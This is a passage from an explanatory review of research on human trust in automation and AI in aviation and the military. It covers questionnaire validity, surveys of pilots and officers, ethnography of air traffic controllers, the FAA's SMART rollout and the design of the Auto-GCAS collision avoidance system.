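But a high alpha does not prove that the items all measure the same thing. Suppose the seven favourable items correlate at 0.7 with each other, the five distrust items do too, and the two groups are uncorrelated. Of the 66 pairs of items, 31 are within a group, so the average correlation is 31 × 0.7 / 66 ≈ 0.33. Alpha is then about 0.85, even though the scale measures two unrelated things.

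Researchers therefore also use factor analysis to look for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. If a scale measures one attitude, a single underlying factor should account for most of this pattern.

The remaining tests concern validity, or whether the scale measures trust and not something else. McGrath and colleagues had people read about AI applications, such as a self-driving car, that performed well or badly, or that treated users fairly or unfairly. Trust scores were higher for the better versions. They also tended to be higher among people who said they generally trust machines, but had little connection with how much people trust other humans. This is useful because theories of trust in automation often leave unclear whether they refer to a general tendency to trust machines or to trust people.

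Together with a few other variables, the scores explained more than 70 percent of the variation in people's intentions to use the applications. Some of this agreement may come from a wish to be consistent, because participants stated their intentions just after rating their trust in the same imaginary system. McGrath and colleagues did not test whether the scores predict behaviour, and professionals working in a simulator often act differently from what their stated trust would suggest.

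### Faults in the checklist, and two alternatives

*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the checklist skews answers towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. A plausible cause is that the five distrust items always come first. Someone who has just denied that an ordinary autopilot is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may be inclined to keep defending it. The bias matters most when researchers interpret a score by itself, such as 5.5 out of 7. If the bias is the same for two systems, the difference between their scores is still informative.

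Shuffling the items would easily deal with an order effect, but it would make new scores harder to compare with old ones. Changing the wording has the same drawback, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering a validated survey can easily invalidate it. Yet more than half of publications modify the checklist, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", according to an estimate cited in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024).

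The item "I am familiar with the system" seems out of place. It describes experience, and an operator can be very familiar with a machine because it keeps failing. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024), an analysis for the US Army Research Laboratory, found that this item fitted poorly with the rest of the checklist. McGrath and colleagues leave it out of their three-item version, which covers only whether people are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. This version is short enough to repeat during a task, so researchers can track how trust changes.

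The Adapted Propensity to Trust in Technology scale, which Sarah Jessup and colleagues published in 2019, measures how inclined a person is to trust automation in general. Its six items are about "automated agents", such as whether the person thinks it is a good idea to rely on them. Because the scale isn't about a particular system, researchers give it to people before they encounter one.

Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI, designed for robots, has 40 items and a 14-item short version. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, act consistently or function successfully. Their answers are mostly beliefs about the robot's trustworthiness, not trust itself. But percentages are useful for studying calibration because researchers can compare them directly with the robot's record, which they can't do with a rating of 6 out of 7 for "dependable." For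 instance, they can compare a soldier's expectation that a robot will succeed 90 percent of the time with its actual success rate of 60 percent.

### Whether distrust is just low trust

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites, so their scoring reverses the distrust items, and a 7 for "The system is deceptive" counts as a 1. Their evidence was that the more closely students associated a word with trust, the less they associated it with distrust (the correlation was −0.95 for trust in machines). This shows that the two words have opposite meanings, but a person could still hold both attitudes towards the same machine. For example, a pilot might trust an AI teammate to manage fuel but distrust its choice of landing site.

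Scharowski and colleagues tested this by showing 1,485 Americans staged videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one behaving well and the other badly. People's trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, which is strong but well short of perfect. A two-factor model also fitted the answers better than a one-factor model, scoring 0.952 against 0.887 on an index where 0.95 or more counts as good. However, neither model met the usual standard on another common index. The Army analysis also found two factors in 503 questionnaires from 91 people who had worked with a simulated autonomous agent to find targets.

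The distrust items might cluster together simply because they are the only negatively worded ones, and people sometimes skim or misread negative items. Scharowski and colleagues concede that this might explain their result, but they think there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but still consider a single overall score acceptable, partly because the items are so consistent with each other. That consistency is weak support for a single score, because two unrelated sets of items can produce an alpha of 0.85.

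Careless answers are a problem for both sides. Wright and colleagues removed questionnaires in which people gave the same rating to most of the distrust items and most of the trust items, because they considered these answers contradictory. Some probably came from people who weren't reading the items. But if trust and distrust are separate, a person could sincerely give both a 5, and the rule would remove the very answers that are evidence of the separation.

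A better test would add items such as "The system is not dependable", which is worded negatively but concerns ordinary reliability. If these items grouped with "deceptive" and "underhanded", wording would be the likely explanation. Until someone settles this, reporting separate scores for trust and distrust seems sensible, because a single scale can give the same middling score to a pilot who knows nothing about a system and a pilot who trusts half its functions and distrusts the rest. The two pilots need different training.

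### What commercial pilots answered

Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025), in *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, wrote their own questions instead of using any of these scales. They ran the survey online from November 2024 to the end of August 2025, and 220 pilots took part. About 41 percent were airline captains, 34 percent were first officers and 12 percent were flight instructors. Two in five had more than 10,000 flying hours. The table combines "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree".

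| Question (shortened) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to assist with pilot tasks | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Confident that AI decides accurately and in time | 35% | 39% | 27% |
| Confident that AI is safe and reliable | 33% | 39% | 29% |
| Would trust AI to prevent a mistake without the pilot's intervention | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| Would trust an AI's decision as much as a human's | 17% | 36% | 47% |
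| Important to understand how AI makes decisions | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Important to have training on the specific system | 83% | 13% | 5% |
| Important to be able to override AI and stay in the loop | 93% | 6% | 1% |

Pilots were much more willing to accept AI as an assistant than as a substitute for their own judgement, and almost all wanted to be able to overrule it. This agrees with what pilots have told interviewers.

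The paper's summary is misleading because it counts neutral answers as agreement in some figures but not in others. It reports that 73 percent of pilots believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions and that 71 percent believe in its safety and reliability, and both figures include neutral answers. The 52 percent figure for trust excludes them, and the paper concludes that pilots think highly of AI but do not trust it much. If neutral answers are excluded throughout, the pattern reverses, with about half the pilots trusting AI to assist them and only a third confident that it is accurate or safe. Perhaps they are happy to accept help from a system they do not consider especially reliable, as long as they can check it. The paper also refers to an "erosion" of trust, but a single survey cannot show change over time.

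The wording makes the answers harder to interpret. The trust question asks "How much do you trust AI to assist with pilot tasks?", but the answer options run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Several questions are double-barrelled, asking about two things at once. A pilot who wants to stay informed but doesn't care about overriding the AI has no good answer to the last question in the table.

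It is also unclear what the pilots thought they were rating. The survey's introduction gave ground-proximity warning systems, which airliners have carried for decades, as an example of simple AI. Some pilots may have had these in mind and others ChatGPT. Only 61 percent said they saw a clear distinction between automation and AI. Surveys that ask about one named system, such as a survey of 142 pilots about Auto-GCAS, avoid this problem.

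### Why 220 answers can mislead

If the 220 pilots were a random sample of all commercial pilots, it would be easy to calculate how far chance might have distorted the results. The 95 percent margin of error for a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* people is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is largest when the proportion *p* is 0.5. For 220 people, the margin is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 220) ≈ 0.066, or 6.6 percentage points. The 52 percent who trust AI to assist them would therefore correspond to between about 45 and 58 percent of the profession.

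But the formula assumes that chance alone decided who answered. Miller and colleagues do not explain how they recruited the pilots, and the pilots chose whether to complete the online survey. People with strong feelings about trust in AI may be more likely to respond.

Suppose 10,000 pilots see a link to a survey, and exactly half of them trust AI. If 2.6 percent of those who trust it respond, and 1.8 percent of those who don't, the researchers receive 130 answers from the first group and 90 from the second. They will report that 59 percent of pilots trust AI. That is 9 points too high, which is more than the margin of error, because of a difference in response rates that nobody would notice. If the survey were ten times as large, the calculated margin would shrink to about 2 points but the estimate would still be 59 percent, so the researchers would be more confident in a wrong answer.

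The bias could equally run the other way, if worried pilots were more likely to respond. Women made up 17 percent of the sample but only about 5 percent of airline pilots worldwide, which suggests that the sample is unusual. This does not show that the trust figures are wrong. Researchers could correct for gender by giving women's answers less weight, but they could not correct for interest in AI, because nobody knows how interested the pilots who ignored the survey are.

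Self-selection distorts large differences between questions less when the same people answered them. It is hard to see how it could explain the gap between the 93 percent who want an override and the 17 percent who trust an AI's decision as much as a human's. The ranking of the answers is probably right even if the percentages are wrong.

### Changing the system at random

A conjoint experiment is a survey in which respondents rate several imaginary systems whose features the researcher varies at random. This design makes better use of a small, unrepresentative group. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes one conducted in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws its future generals and admirals. Nearly a hundred gave usable answers, according to Lushenko's earlier article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre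 at West Point.

Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology to fight a peer adversary. The description specified nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, who regulated it, and how many civilians died. The officer rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, then did the same for eight more random combinations of features. Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

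Because the features vary independently, systems with maximum precision have, on average, the same mix of casualties, autonomy and everything else as systems with moderate precision. Any consistent difference in trust between them must therefore be due to precision. The average rating was 0.70 at maximum precision and 0.59 at moderate precision, so the effect is 0.11. Researchers call this the average marginal component effect. These were the main ones:

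| Feature | Comparison | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | full instead of shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Regulation | international instead of none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | gathering intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | high instead of medium | +0.05 |

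Civilian deaths affected trust far more than anything else, lowering it by 0.31, or about one and a quarter points on the original five-point scale. It made no clear difference whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China, Russia or an ally had also adopted it. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but American regulation produced almost the same average trust (0.66 against 0.67), so the officers may simply have wanted some oversight.

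Random variation makes the causal claims credible for these officers, but the effects may be larger or smaller in other groups of soldiers. The officers may not be typical, and Lushenko calls them a convenience sample in the earlier article. Each officer gave nine ratings, for a total of over 800, but these carry less information about other officers than 800 ratings from different people would. When he repeated the survey with nearly 500 officer cadets, they were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept a less accurate system if it helped the mission.

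It is also debatable whether the officers were rating trust. Lee and See's definition requires uncertainty, and these officers knew how many people the system had killed. A low rating after hundreds of civilian deaths may express disapproval rather than distrust. It is also unclear which setting the results apply to. The 2026 paper presents them as evidence about AI that advises on strategy, while the earlier article treats the same survey as evidence about fighting alongside machines on the battlefield, which fits the scenario better. Officers may weigh similar considerations in both settings, as Lushenko argues, but the experiment didn't test this.

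### Comparing trust with performance

None of these surveys can show whether trust is calibrated, because calibration depends on how good the system is. A small drone study is an especially clear example. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that interprets images and text to help an operator supervise a drone looking for casualties. Seven people tried it in a simulation for about five minutes, then rated whether its support felt reliable and its behaviour predictable. Their average trust was 4.64 out of 5. Their ratings of mental demand also fell with the assistant, from 2.29 to 1.43 on a five-point scale.

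Saha and colleagues did not measure how often the assistant was right. A score of 4.64 might be appropriate if it gave good advice 95 percent of the time, but would be alarming if it misjudged one casualty in three. In that case, the lower workload might mean that people had stopped checking its advice. Either way, the seven participants may not have seen it make a serious mistake in five minutes. All of them had experience with fast keyboard games, but the paper does not describe any as emergency responders, who might notice errors that other people would miss.

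The researchers could have given some participants a deliberately worse assistant. If trust stayed at 4.64, it would clearly not be tracking performance.

The US Army has tried a similar approach with real equipment. The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023. For the center's work on weapons, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to live fire with armed drones and a four-legged robot (*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). At several events the soldiers answered trust questionnaires before training, after training and again after using the machines, so researchers can see whether trust changed with experience. In one live-fire trial, three groups used a drone that performed better for some groups than for others, which provides a comparison that the triage study lacked.

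Mezzacappa and colleagues thought that general scales such as the Jian checklist overlook what matters in battle, so they worked with experienced soldiers to write new items comparing the AI with a "battle buddy". The items covered tasks such as providing covering fire, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out orders to kill without supervision. A factor analysis of data from three of the events produced four factors. The first concerned whether the machine worked and followed the plan, the second its danger or negligence, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust that loaded in the wrong direction. The team concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed confusing and double-barrelled questions.

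The small sample may be another reason. Those three events involved 67 soldiers, whereas Scharowski and colleagues aimed for at least 700 responses per condition to test a twelve-item scale. Few armies could spare that many infantry. A practical compromise would be to give soldiers the short general scale alongside the new battlefield items, and check whether scores on both change when the weapon's performance does. The weapons would also have to last long enough, since the live-fire trial ended when all three drones had broken.

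## Observing air traffic controllers at work

Interviews and surveys depend on what operators say about themselves, but ethnographers also watch them work. They spend a long time in a workplace, observing people and talking to them, to find out how they actually use their tools and divide up their tasks. This suits the study of trust because some of the best evidence is small habits, such as checking a second screen, that an operator may not think to mention in an interview. Researchers began using ethnography to study British air traffic control more than thirty years ago.

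### How ethnographers work

An ethnographer in an operations room sits near the controllers during ordinary shifts and takes field notes, including on routines so familiar that the controllers no longer notice them. Watching alone rarely explains why a controller did something. A controller who ignores a warning that two aircraft may come too close may distrust the warning system, but she may also have dealt with the problem already or be too busy to respond. The observer asks her about it when she has a free moment. If she says that the system always gives a false warning at that point on the route, the observer can watch whether her colleagues also ignore warnings there, and whether they ever take one seriously.

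Ethnographers then look for themes in their notes and transcripts, much as interview researchers do, but they can also compare what people say with what they do. Controllers may sincerely say that they always double-check a tool, while the field notes show that they stop when traffic is heavy.

Sociologists and computer scientists at Lancaster University published the first such studies of UK air traffic control in 1992. Controllers then worked mainly with radar and paper flight strips, each carrying the details of one flight. They wrote on the strips and arranged them in racks by hand. The Lancaster researchers found that sorting the strips by hand made controllers look at each flight and notice problems early, so having a computer sort them could have removed an informal safety check.

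Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, credit the Lancaster work with beginning a "turn to the social" in system design, in which engineers took more interest in how people work together before deciding what to build. The Lancaster studies and the sociologist Diane Vaughan's research in American facilities between 1998 and 2003 both drew attention to how much controllers rely on trusting one another. Trust in technology hardly came up in either, perhaps because controllers at the time used tools such as paper strips, which do not warn of collisions and so cannot raise false alarms.

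### Project Bluebird

Today's controllers have tools that warn them of possible conflicts between aircraft. Project Bluebird aims to go much further by showing that AI agents can manage aircraft safely at increasing levels of competence. It is a partnership between NATS, the main British provider of air traffic control, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research. Procter and Rouncefield study how controllers trust their current tools and each other, so that designers will know what kind of workplace they are designing agents for.

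For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and watched trainees receive instruction in simulators. Simulator sessions are probably a good place to watch, because instructors have to put into words what experienced controllers do without comment. The researchers also recorded discussions, lasting an hour on average, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college. They used the interviews to check their understanding of what they had seen and to explore some of the issues further.

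Each controller is responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector, and must keep the aircraft in it a minimum distance apart. Once they are safely separated, the controller also tries to get them through quickly and with as few instructions as possible. When an aircraft moves to the next sector, the two controllers agree on its heading and height at the boundary. They call this agreement a coordination, and they consider it bad controlling to hand over an aircraft in any other way.

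### Trust contours

The conflict detection tool uses the instructions controllers have already given to aircraft to predict whether any two will come too close within a certain time. One controller said that such a tool could overload you when you wanted an aircraft to climb, because at least half of the problems it pointed out "were never conflicts". Controllers had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another controller said that 90 percent of what a tool did was "spot on", but that they would watch it and "not fully trust it" in situations where it had caught them out before.

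Procter and Rouncefield call this pattern of higher and lower trust a controller's *trust contours*, after the lines that show height on a map. A controller learns in which situations the tool is dependable and in which to check it, rather than trusting or distrusting it as a whole. In Lee and See's terms, this trust is specific, and it also has good resolution if the contours are accurate.

The papers tend to use "contours" for both the controller's trust and the tool's trustworthiness. These can differ, because a controller's mental map of a tool can be wrong. A controller who has seen twenty false alerts at the same point on a route has good reason to expect another, but the next alert there may be real.

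One controller described a tool that was wrong half the time, and the other described one that was wrong only a tenth of the time. They may have meant different tools, but both remarks could be true of the same one. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 100 are heading for a conflict. It flags all 100, but also flags 100 harmless pairs. It is right about 900 of the 1,000 pairs, or 90 percent, although half of its 200 alerts are false. A designer told only that the tool is right 90 percent of the time would think it excellent, but might want to replace it if told only that half its alerts are false.

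Controllers learn where a tool is weak partly from each other. They work in watches, which are groups that share a shift pattern. One controller described picking up shortcuts by watching colleagues and asking them why they did things. Another said that different watches interpret information from the same equipment differently. Sharing experience lets a new member learn about a false alarm before encountering it, but it could also spread a mistake through a whole watch. Comparing how two watches treat the same kind of alert would be a good way to look for such mistakes, but neither paper does this.

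The 2026 paper describes four resources that controllers use to decide how far to trust a tool:

- They recognise unusual cases in which their own experience, or a colleague's, suggests that the tool needs checking.
- They draw on their understanding of how the tool works.
- When in doubt, they question its output and compare it with what their other tools show.
- Their training tells them never to rely solely on tools when making a decision.

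The third is the closest controllers come to testing trustworthiness while they work. For example, a controller who doubts a conflict alert might look at the radar display to see whether the two aircraft are converging. The check is most useful when the tools can fail separately. If both take an aircraft's height from the same faulty data, they will agree but both be wrong. The controllers in the 2025 paper used a system that combines a radar display with conflict detection. It would be useful to know how often these share a source of error, but Procter and Rouncefield do not discuss this.

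### Trust in colleagues and in the institution

Tools are only one of three things that controllers trust. *Interpersonal* trust, or trust in colleagues, also varies by degree. With an experienced colleague whose style they know well, controllers take operational shortcuts and leave more of the coordination unspoken, which gets aircraft through the sector faster and saves fuel. With a newcomer or a stranger, they work more formally and make their intentions explicit. They also watch how busy their colleagues are, so they know when someone is free to help and when to leave them alone.

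*Institutional* trust is trust in the organisation that trains controllers and holds them to account. Controllers must train on a sector and pass a formal assessment, called validation, before they may work it. A controller can therefore assume that a stranger at the next desk has a basic level of competence, and adjust that judgement as they work together. Procter and Rouncefield call the combination of interpersonal, institutional and technological trust a "trust architecture", and argue that anyone who introduces AI agents must adapt it rather than replace it.

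Procter and Rouncefield consider two jobs for an agent. It could control the sector while a human supervises and steps in if a proposed action seems wrong, or it could recommend actions to a human who remains in control. In either case the controller would need to judge whether an action is appropriate, so the researchers want agents whose behaviour is transparent enough for controllers to learn the agents' weaknesses. They also want interfaces that help controllers adjust their trust as they work, so that controllers do not have to do all the adapting.

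Controllers who supervise an agent may also lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes. UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay validated, and it is unclear whether watching an agent would give them equivalent practice. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and keeping some hands-on controlling.

Their most encouraging claim is that AI tools need not be perfect to be useful, because controllers already work safely with imperfect ones. This seems right for an agent that gives advice, if its errors follow a pattern people can learn, but it is less reassuring for an agent that runs a sector. A conflict detection tool that is wrong one time in ten mostly wastes attention if its errors are false alarms, but an agent that gives aircraft the wrong instruction that often would be intolerable. If an agent's errors are very rare, a controller might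 work beside it for years without learning where it is weak.

### How much the fieldwork can establish

The tools that Procter and Rouncefield observed display information and give warnings, but the controller decides what to do, so they are not AI agents. The findings therefore describe how controllers come to trust tools with fairly stable weaknesses. They do not show whether the same habits would work with a system that takes the initiative.

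Procter and Rouncefield could fairly reply that they need to understand how trust works in the present system before they can ask whether new technology brings new problems. Without that baseline, nobody could tell which habits an AI agent had disrupted. This justifies the research, but their recommendations for AI agents remain hypotheses until someone observes controllers working with one.

An ethnographer's account depends on where they sit, what they write down and how they interpret it. Asking controllers about what happened helps, though controllers who share a blind spot with the observer will not correct it. Controllers may also be more careful when a stranger is watching. Spending a long time in the room reduces this effect, because people tend to get used to an observer and have work to do. In this case the observers belong to a project that is developing the agents, so a second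 study by outsiders would be worthwhile.

The two papers give readers little material to interpret for themselves. The 2025 paper quotes five remarks by controllers and the 2026 paper quotes none. Neither reproduces a field note, follows a particular alert from its appearance on screen to the controller's decision, or states how many hours of observation were done. The published evidence is thus mostly what controllers said, although the main advantage of observation is that it records what they did. Both papers are short, and Procter and Rouncefield say that a full account is in preparation, which may supply the missing detail.

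The fieldwork also cannot provide rates. "At least half" and "90 percent" are two people's impressions, and nobody checked them against a log of alerts. The papers don't report how often controllers dismissed an alert that turned out to be real, which would matter most for safety. Such dismissals are presumably so rare that an observer could sit in the room for months without seeing one.

Ethnographers generally answer that they are asking a different question. A log might record that controllers overrode 40 percent of alerts, but not that they had learned from a colleague which ones to ignore, or that they checked the rest against another display. An engineer who saw only the log could easily mistake skilled filtering for distrust and try to make controllers comply more often. This is a good defence of using ethnography to find out how trust works, but it does not support the 2025 paper's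 stronger claim that air traffic control is safe and dependable even though its tools sometimes aren't. That claim is probably true, but the evidence for it is the accident record, and a study of two operations rooms could not establish it.

The two methods would be most useful in combination. Ethnographers could identify the situations in which controllers say a tool is unreliable, and engineers could then check the alert logs to see whether it is. That would test whether the contours are accurate, at least for the sectors studied. The differences between watches are a reason for some caution about assuming that controllers elsewhere have similar contours.

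### The SMART rollout in the United States

While British researchers were studying what controllers might need from AI agents, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using an AI system called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which predicts where air traffic will exceed capacity and recommends changes to routes and departure times. According to *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026), the company Air Space Intelligence is supplying SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract awarded in June 2026. The FAA launched it on 21 September at the three main airports around Washington.

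SMART is less like an AI teammate than the agents envisioned in Project Bluebird are. In a one-page summary, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA describes a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

In *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, Pope (2026) explains that a recommendation also passes through several groups of people. The system draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and the number of controllers on duty. FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to the relevant facilities. Local managers then decide whether to act. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which reposts a report by Ars Technica, attributes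 that decision to local controllers instead.

The difference affects whose trust in SMART researchers need to study. If managers decide whether to follow a recommendation, the controllers at the radar screens have to handle the resulting traffic, even if they distrust SMART. Researchers would then need to study at least the specialists, the managers and the controllers.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said at the launch that it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not comment on how the system would affect controllers, according to NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). This suggests that the FAA gave up an easy way to learn about controllers' concerns beforehand, and perhaps to earn some institutional trust. It is not evidence that controllers distrust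 the system. One retired controller told NPR that it would be "another tool in the toolbox", and his main doubt was whether it would solve the shortage of controllers.

On 9 October, 25 Democratic members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART, as Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA Must Pause Use of AI-Based SMART ATC System, Lawmakers Say*. In their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they said they had seen no safety evaluation and had heard from several sources that frontline staff learned of the rollout only days in advance, or not at all. They worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, particularly among people who are already overworked. They also asked several questions that a trust researcher might ask: how much weight staff should give to the recommendations, whether controllers can override one that local managers have accepted,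 and whether anyone records which recommendations people accept and reject.

In response, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace, while his department said that the system does not actively manage planes in flight, Shepardson reports. Human control limits the danger, because SMART cannot itself send two aircraft towards each other, but it does not answer the questions about testing and training. Automation bias is also a problem precisely when a human has the final say, because the human may approve a bad recommendation without examining it.

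The FAA went ahead with the expansion, extending SMART on 10 November to the airspace of all 22 American en route centres, which handle aircraft flying between airports. This was 50 days after the launch, although the lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come first. The FAA credited the system with helping to reroute 180 flights, which on average took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 fewer gallons of fuel. Pope notes that the FAA's announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions.

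Three days later, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they still had no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART before expanding it. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout, and asked for a reply by 30 November.

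Nobody appears to have published data on whether controllers trust SMART. The FAA's figures cover time and fuel, but not how many recommendations people rejected. If 180 reroutes came from 200 recommendations, managers accepted 90% of them, but if they came from 2,000, managers accepted only 9%. The FAA could calculate this rate, and check whether managers accept the right recommendations, by logging each decision and its outcome, though the rate would measure compliance rather than trust. Finding out what controllers think would be harder if the reports of retaliation are true, because employees who fear for their jobs are unlikely to speak frankly to an interviewer or behave naturally in front of an observer.

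## A system followed for years: automatic ground collision avoidance in fighters

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) pulls up a fighter that is about to hit the ground. Trust in it is far better documented than trust in SMART. Researchers studied its test pilots and then three years of ordinary squadron flying. Their studies are the fullest field record of how professionals come to accept a machine that takes control from them.

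The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) exists because pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground. They may be disoriented, overloaded or unconscious from high G-forces. The US Air Force lost 34 F-16s this way between 1992 and 2004, and 24 people died, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). Warning systems had not lowered the crash rate in fighters, and they cannot help a pilot who has passed out. Even so, pilots put up "fierce resistance" to Auto-GCAS during its development, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air accident investigators.

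### How the system decides when to take over

Auto-GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path and compares that path with the ground below. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Pilots can override a recovery or switch the system off.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues trace the design back to 1984 in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. They list its three rules in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots turn off systems that annoy them, and the system cannot prevent a crash when it is off.

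To follow the rule about not impeding the mission, the engineers needed to know when pilots would find a recovery annoying. They ran flight tests in 1997 with Sweden, which had joined after American money for the project ran out. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The *nuisance budget* is the time between the moment a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment the aircraft's best possible recovery would still clear the ground. It came to about 1.5 seconds.

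Earlier projects had defined nuisance by height above the ground, which works badly because the height an aircraft needs depends on its speed and the steepness of its dive. If an aircraft flies at constant speed *v* and pulls up at a steady 5 g from a dive of angle θ, then before levelling out it loses

height = (v² / g) × ln((5 − cos θ) / 4)

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 250 metres per second, it loses about 210 metres from a 30-degree dive and 750 metres from a 60-degree dive. It also descends 190 metres (at 30 degrees) or 325 metres (at 60 degrees) during the 1.5 seconds before the pull-up. A recovery that uses the whole budget would therefore start at about 400 metres in the shallow dive and nearly 1,100 metres in the steep one. A system that always acted at 1,100 metres would infuriate pilots in shallow dives, while one that always acted at 400 metres would let them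 crash from steep ones. The real calculation is harder, because the aircraft also has to roll level and build up to 5 g, and the ground is rarely flat.

The system has to start its recovery a little early because the map, the aircraft's position and the prediction of how the aircraft will respond can all be slightly wrong. The 1.5 seconds has to cover these errors. If they required more margin than that, no setting would be both safe and free of nuisance recoveries.

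The budget also explains why the system doesn't just warn the pilot. Even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery, so a warning early enough to work comes at least half a second sooner than the limit allows. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a nuisance-free warning system. This assumes that pilots mind an early warning as much as an early takeover, which isn't obvious, since they can ignore a warning. But pilots who get used to ignoring warnings may also ignore one they need to act on.

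When the system detects a possible collision, two arrowheads called chevrons appear at the left and right of the pilot's head-up display and move towards each other. They meet when 1.5 seconds remain, and the aircraft pulls up.

### The test pilots and engineers

From 2012 to 2014, Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led a study of the people preparing Auto-GCAS for service. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports on 15 experimental test pilots, who had worked with the system for a median of two and a half years. All were white and born in the United States, and 14 were men.

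The team had planned two-hour interviews, but the pilots were too busy, so each pilot filled in an online questionnaire and then gave a shorter interview based on the answers. The researchers also watched test missions from briefing to debriefing, attended the pilots' conferences, and joined them for meals and drinks after work. They analysed the material with methods from grounded theory.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) report in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the absence of false alarms did most to earn the pilots' trust. Pilots said that the system did not pull up sooner than they would have. They also trusted it because they had seen it work in tests, the chevrons helped them anticipate its manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre was the one they had learned in training. Most strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers behind the system,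 and some trusted Auto-GCAS more, even before flying it, because they thought its developers were competent.

Eleven of the pilots marked their initial and final trust on a graph of trust against the system's capability, where a diagonal line showed trust that matched capability. They tended to start well below the line and finish slightly below it. Koltai and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to "healthy scepticism", the habit test pilots learn in training of withholding some trust until a system has proved itself.

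The graph is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because the pilots estimated the system's capability as well as their trust. A pilot who greatly overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would still land on the diagonal. The pilots also recalled their initial trust after years of experience, and may have exaggerated their early scepticism.

In a parallel study, Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12. The engineers drew a similar path from undertrust towards the diagonal, and they predicted the pilots' path fairly well. One engineer marked separate points for pilots' trust that the system would save the aircraft and their trust that it would stay out of the way. That distinction seems worth keeping, since a pilot could be confident about one and doubtful about the other.

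The test pilots also revealed several threats to trust. Some repeated a rumour that Auto-GCAS had failed to prevent a crash, though the aircraft did not have it. Others had flown with a different system and believed it was Auto-GCAS. A number said Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they were too competent to need it themselves.

Pilots could also trust the system too much. Three of the 15 said that having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one pilot had been more comfortable flying lower because of it. Pilots disagreed about the chevrons because of this risk. Supporters argued that the chevrons let a pilot recover before the system had to, while opponents feared that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could get. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational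 use typically wanted them on.

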